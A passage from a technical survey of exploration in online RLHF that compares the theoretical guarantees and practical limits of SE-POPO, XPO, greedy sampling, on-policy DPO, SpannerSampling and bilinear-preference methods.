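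At $p = 50\%$, a one-percentage-point error in the probability changes the reward difference by only 0.04. At $p = 99.3\%$, with the same margin of error, the true probability could be anywhere from 98.3% to 100%, so the reward difference could be about 4.1 or more, with no upper limit.

This matters most when one of the two responses is weak. Suppose the current policy can write P, with a reward of 5, or Q, with a reward of 4, and the reference policy writes W, with a reward of 0. P beats W 99.3% of the time and Q beats W 98.2% of the time. The learner would need roughly 1,000 of these duels, 500 for each response, to tell with 95% confidence whether P or Q is better. If it compared P with Q directly, a majority vote over 11 duels would be right 95% of the time. XPO's theoretical version always takes one response from the reference policy, so it relies on the kind of comparison that requires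 more duels.

Xie and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm could avoid the exponential factor. Chen and colleagues answer with SE-POPO, which makes two changes. Its bonus is optimistic about the chance of winning instead of the reward. And the policy that writes the second response, called the *sampler*, improves during training:

1. The sampler starts as the reference policy.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the sampler and retrains with the new bonus.
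3. A mixture of the policies from these rounds becomes the next sampler.
4. The learner repeats steps 2 and 3 about $R$ times.

If the sampler is far worse than the best response, the best response beats it almost every time. The learner's win rate against the sampler approaches that level, which is only possible if the new policy is clearly better than the sampler. Each repetition therefore raises the reward by at least a fixed amount. Once the sampler is nearly as good as the best response, choices are no longer near-certain, and converting win probabilities into rewards costs a factor proportional to $R$ instead of an exponential one. The number of comparisons in the resulting bound grows as $R^7$:

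| Reward range $R$ | Chance that the best response beats the worst | XPO's factor, $e^{4R}$ | SE-POPO's factor, $R^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 3,000 | 128 |
| 3 | 95% | 160,000 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | 10 million |

The last two columns omit constants and the other terms in each bound, so they show how fast the bounds grow, not how many comparisons either method needs. Doubling the reward range still multiplies SE-POPO's factor by 128.

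The theorem also has demanding conditions. It assumes that the probability of each choice is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the pair. A reward that is linear in a few features doesn't generally produce such probabilities, because the sigmoid is nonlinear, so $d$ may have to be much larger than in a linear reward model. An appendix extends the result to other preference models. The theorem also requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds per repetition. For a million rounds, that means well below 0.001, whereas Kim and colleagues put the usual setting at 0.01 to 0.1.

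For their experiments, Chen and colleagues dropped half of the bonus because generating new responses for it at every training step was too slow. They prove that this does little harm when $\beta$ is small enough. They then ran three rounds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On AlpacaEval 2, SE-POPO scored 40.1, XPO 38.2 and DPO 36.1. On held-out prompts judged by the training rater, the win rates were 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4%. Xie and colleagues found that AlpacaEval results can vary by three or four points between runs, and these gaps are no larger. All three methods used the same rater, so the experiment doesn't test whether SE-POPO handles larger reward ranges better.

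A separate test of the sampler by Chen and colleagues is more relevant. They ran ordinary DPO in two ways, drawing either both responses from the latest policy or one from the latest policy and one from the starting policy. After three rounds, the first version beat the starting model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. They report a bigger difference in average reward, although the two third-round values appear to be swapped in their table. As printed, the values favour the second version, which contradicts both their text and their main results. The first version's advantage fits their explanation that a policy that nearly always beats a weak opponent has little left to learn from it.

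### Optimism that leads to the wrong comparison

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, September 2025) showed that optimistic learners can also fail by comparing the wrong responses. Its first example, which concerns VPO, has one prompt and three responses, each of which the reference policy generates a third of the time. Response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have a reward of 0. VPO measures optimism against a baseline, which in this example consists mostly of A.

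If the first comparison doesn't include A, the learner has no data on how B and C compare with A. The most optimistic reward function then gives at least one of B and C the maximum reward and gives A zero, so the policy produces almost nothing but B and C. Comparing B with C reveals nothing about A, so the mistake persists. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, Li and Yan's result implies at least a 16% chance that the policy falls short by half a point or more for 11,000 rounds. The optimism causes this failure. If the learner had kept sampling the reference policy, more than half of its pairs would have included A.

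Drawing the second response from the baseline, as the theoretical versions of XPO and SELM do, is an obvious repair, but Li and Yan's second example shows that it can fail too. The reference policy nearly always writes a very bad response, and both good responses beat it so reliably that the learner can't tell them apart, as with P, Q and W. The proven damage is much smaller here, though, because the theorem guarantees only a 1-in-64 chance of a shortfall of at least 0.01.

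Li and Yan's own algorithm draws one response from the latest policy and one from the policy before it, and it measures optimism against the latest policy. The baseline therefore improves in every round, whereas SE-POPO's sampler improves only at intervals. Under a condition on how far the reference policy departs from human preferences, they prove a regret of order

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

with no exponential factors. If $\beta$ is close to zero, this is the usual $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 after a million rounds. It is about 1,400 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 10,000 when $\beta$ is 1. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm without exponential factors must accept a slower rate of this kind.

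The proof covers only a problem with no prompts and a fixed list of $A$ responses, and the bound grows with $A^2$. With 100 responses, rewards between 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, the bound is not useful until about 120 million comparisons, even ignoring constants and logarithms. A language model can write far more than 100 responses. The objection to earlier methods may be more useful in practice than the bound. Infomax avoids this particular objection if response A is on the shortlist, because it measures the uncertainty of the same comparison it shows.

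### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

Some theorists have reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that ordinary sampling can explore enough by itself. Wu and colleagues study *greedy sampling*, which uses no bonus, ensemble or confidence set. In each round, the learner fits its preference model to all comparisons so far and computes the policy that would be best if that model were exact. It then compares a response from this policy with one from the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove a regret of

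$$O\big(e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the allowed risk of failure, and $d$ measures how long new comparisons can keep revealing things that earlier ones did not.

The KL penalty makes this possible in two ways. First, it keeps the best policy close to the reference policy. For any rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy produces each response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy does. Sampling from the reference policy therefore produces every response the best policy favors at some minimum rate. Second, the penalty reduces the loss from small errors. Without it, a slight error in the rewards can switch the policy entirely to a worse response, and the loss is proportional to the error. The penalty limits this switch to a small shift in probabilities, which makes the loss proportional to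 the square of the error. If the error after $t$ comparisons is about $1/\sqrt t$, the squared errors add up to about $\log T$ over $T$ comparisons, while the errors themselves would add up to about $\sqrt T$.

The weak point is the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and about $10^{43}$ when $\beta$ is 0.01. Wu and colleagues' simulations used six responses, five-dimensional features, and a $\beta$ of 1, where the factor hardly matters. Greedy sampling accumulated slightly more regret than the optimistic methods in those simulations. The regret also counts only the learned policy's response, but users of a live product would also see a response from the untrained reference policy in every round.

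Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO, in which the current policy writes both responses. They argue that passive exploration gets better as training proceeds. A first batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more relevant responses and corrects the policy more accurately. If every batch is larger than a threshold set by the coverage, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor in each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Offline training has no such feedback and pays for poor coverage throughout:

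| Method | Comparisons needed for error $\varepsilon$, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | $C/\varepsilon^2$ |
| On-policy DPO | The larger of $D^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(D/\varepsilon)$ |

Here $C$ is the coverage threshold, which is high when coverage is poor, and $D$ is the maximum distance between the starting policy's weights and the best ones. With $C = 10{,}000$, $D = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline DPO would need about a million comparisons and on-policy DPO about 39,000.

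The guarantee requires much larger batches than these figures suggest. The theorem assumes linear softmax policies, Bradley-Terry raters and a best policy whose responses vary in every feature. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward scale, which Kim and colleagues set aside by assuming bounded rewards. With ten features, rewards between −1 and 1 and an error that halves in each round, each batch would have to be more than 20 million times the coverage threshold, up to an unspecified constant. The mechanism may still work with ordinary batches, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The analysis also suggests that developers should use larger batches early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end for precision.

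At first sight, both results conflict with Xie and colleagues' Proposition 2.1, which shows that passive exploration can fail for exponentially long when $\beta$ is small. Xie and colleagues add that the failure also affects DPO with large batches and offline DPO, so sampling from the current policy doesn't prevent it. The difference lies in what each result assumes about rare responses:

| Result | Who writes the pair | Treatment of rare good responses |
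|---|---|---|
| Proposition 2.1 | Current policy writes both | The best response is rare by construction, and finding it takes at least about $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds |
| Greedy sampling | Current and reference policies | The regret bound includes the cost of finding them, through the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ |
| On-policy DPO | Current policy writes both | Every batch must be large enough to make up for poor coverage |
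| XPO | Current and reference policies, with a bonus | No factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but the learner must minimise a non-convex loss exactly |

So the theorems all imply that passive exploration starts slowly if the starting policy rarely writes good responses. Kim and colleagues explicitly acknowledge this, and their fast rate applies once a batch is large enough. They also propose a form of deliberate exploration to avoid the slow start. Their modified sampler draws half of its responses from a distribution designed to test every feature, which removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. But the learner must first solve a design problem for every prompt, over all possible responses, which is impractical for text.

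Whether a developer needs deliberate exploration therefore depends largely on the starting model. Ordinary sampling will soon find good responses that turn up once in 100 samples, but waiting for one that turns up once in 268,000, as in the example for $\beta = 0.01$, would take more comparisons than the 2026 system's headline budget of 20,000. Foster and colleagues cite several studies that found good coverage in existing models on tasks of interest. Consistent with this, Li, Oh and Li found that the bonus in GEB added little on ordinary chat and more on maths problems chosen because the starting model usually failed them.

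### What the base model has to supply

Exploration can reduce the number of comparisons without reducing the number of responses that the learner has to generate. Foster and colleagues count the two separately. They measure coverage by how much more often the best policy writes a response than the reference policy does, in the worst case:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

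They then consider learners that can discover responses only by sampling from the model. In their worst case, one hidden response has a high reward and the reference policy almost never generates it. The learner can sample until the hidden response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws, or it can search for a policy that generates it more often, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of features. If there are enough features, the learner must therefore generate a number of responses that grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$ or exponentially with $1/\beta$, whichever is smaller, unless it receives feedback on a sizeable share of all possible responses.

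The lower bound holds even if the learner can sample from any policy in its class, so updating the policy doesn't avoid it. But the hidden response is a worst case with no intermediate steps. SEA and the 2026 system can benefit from updating the policy on tasks that have such steps, like the earlier example of three writing habits, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rated responses and whose sampling cost depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$ in roughly the way the lower bound requires:

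1. For each prompt, the learner draws many pairs from the reference policy. It asks for feedback only if a pair's features differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not tested well.
2. It fits a linear reward to the feedback.
3. To imitate a better policy, it draws many responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. It ignores the estimate wherever the evidence is thin.
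4. It requests feedback on the accepted responses and repeats steps 2 and 3.

The main version receives a numerical reward for each response, but Foster and colleagues say it extends readily to comparisons. The first step resembles the shortlists in practical systems, but the theorem's bounds on ratings and computation are far higher. With ten features, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and the target error at 0.1, the bounds come to about 10,000 ratings and $10^{10} \times C_{\text{cov}}$ generated responses, leaving out constants and logarithms. The trained system also needs about $C_{\text{cov}}$ drafts for every answer it gives a user.

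Foster and colleagues prove that methods like XPO can't match this guarantee. Such methods change the training loss and explore only with policies from the class they are training. In the worst case, no such method can both use little feedback and run in polynomial time. This result favours shortlists over exploration bonuses in theory, but it doesn't show which works better on a particular task.

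A further result shows that exploring token by token can reduce the computation needed. Suppose a good response has 100 tokens, and the reference policy gives each of them half the probability that the best policy does. The ratio between the two policies' probabilities is then $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, for the whole response, but only 2 for each token. If the best policy can be written as a linear model of each next token, which is an extra assumption, the computation depends on the ratio per token. T-POP also explores token by token, but the theorem doesn't cover its algorithm.

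### Preferences that no reward can describe

All the guarantees that rely on rewards fail if raters' combined preferences form a cycle, as they do in the pizza example. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling also achieves logarithmic regret without a reward, again with a factor that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove that factor for a more specific model of preferences:

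$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\phi(x,y)^\top\, \Theta\, \phi(x,y')\big), \qquad \Theta^\top = -\Theta$$

The condition on the matrix $\Theta$ ensures that the two responses' chances of winning add up to one. If each topping has its own feature, in the order pepperoni, mushroom, Hawaiian, this matrix reproduces the pizza votes:

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.69 & -0.69\\ -0.69 & 0 & 0.69\\ 0.69 & -0.69 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

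The entries work because $\sigma(0.69)$ is about two-thirds, the share of the votes that each winner gets.

Because no response is best, the learner looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy beats once the penalty for leaving the reference policy is included. Without the penalty, this is the von Neumann winner. Lee and colleagues measure a policy by how far its win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half. A policy that always serves pepperoni wins a third of the time against one that always serves Hawaiian, so it falls short by one-sixth. A policy that serves each topping a third of the time has no shortfall.

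The learner again samples greedily, using the equilibrium for its current estimate of $\Theta$. For $d$ features, the regret grows as the smaller of $d^4(\log T)^2/\beta$ and $d^2\sqrt T$, ignoring other factors. According to Lee and colleagues, the earlier greedy bound has a factor of $e^{9/\beta}$ in this setting, which is about $10^{39}$ when $\beta$ is 0.1.

The exponential factor disappears partly because of an extra assumption. The learner must know of a policy whose responses vary by at least $C_{\min}$ in every direction of the feature space, which makes poor coverage much less of a problem. The bounds grow as $C_{\min}$ shrinks. Lee and colleagues focus on cases where $C_{\min}$ is close to 1, but if their features have Euclidean length at most 1, $C_{\min}$ can't exceed $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, a million comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$, the smaller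 bound would then allow a loss of more than four wins per comparison, which is no restriction. The learner must also compute the equilibrium exactly, and no method is available for doing this with policies over all possible texts.

A practical system could still use the preference model without the proof. In the 2026 system, the policy update uses the reward model only to predict the chance that one response beats another, and a model with a matrix like $\Theta$ could predict this too. Infomax also needs only these probabilities. The developer would have to replace the step that trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, because no response ranks highest or lowest when preferences form a cycle.
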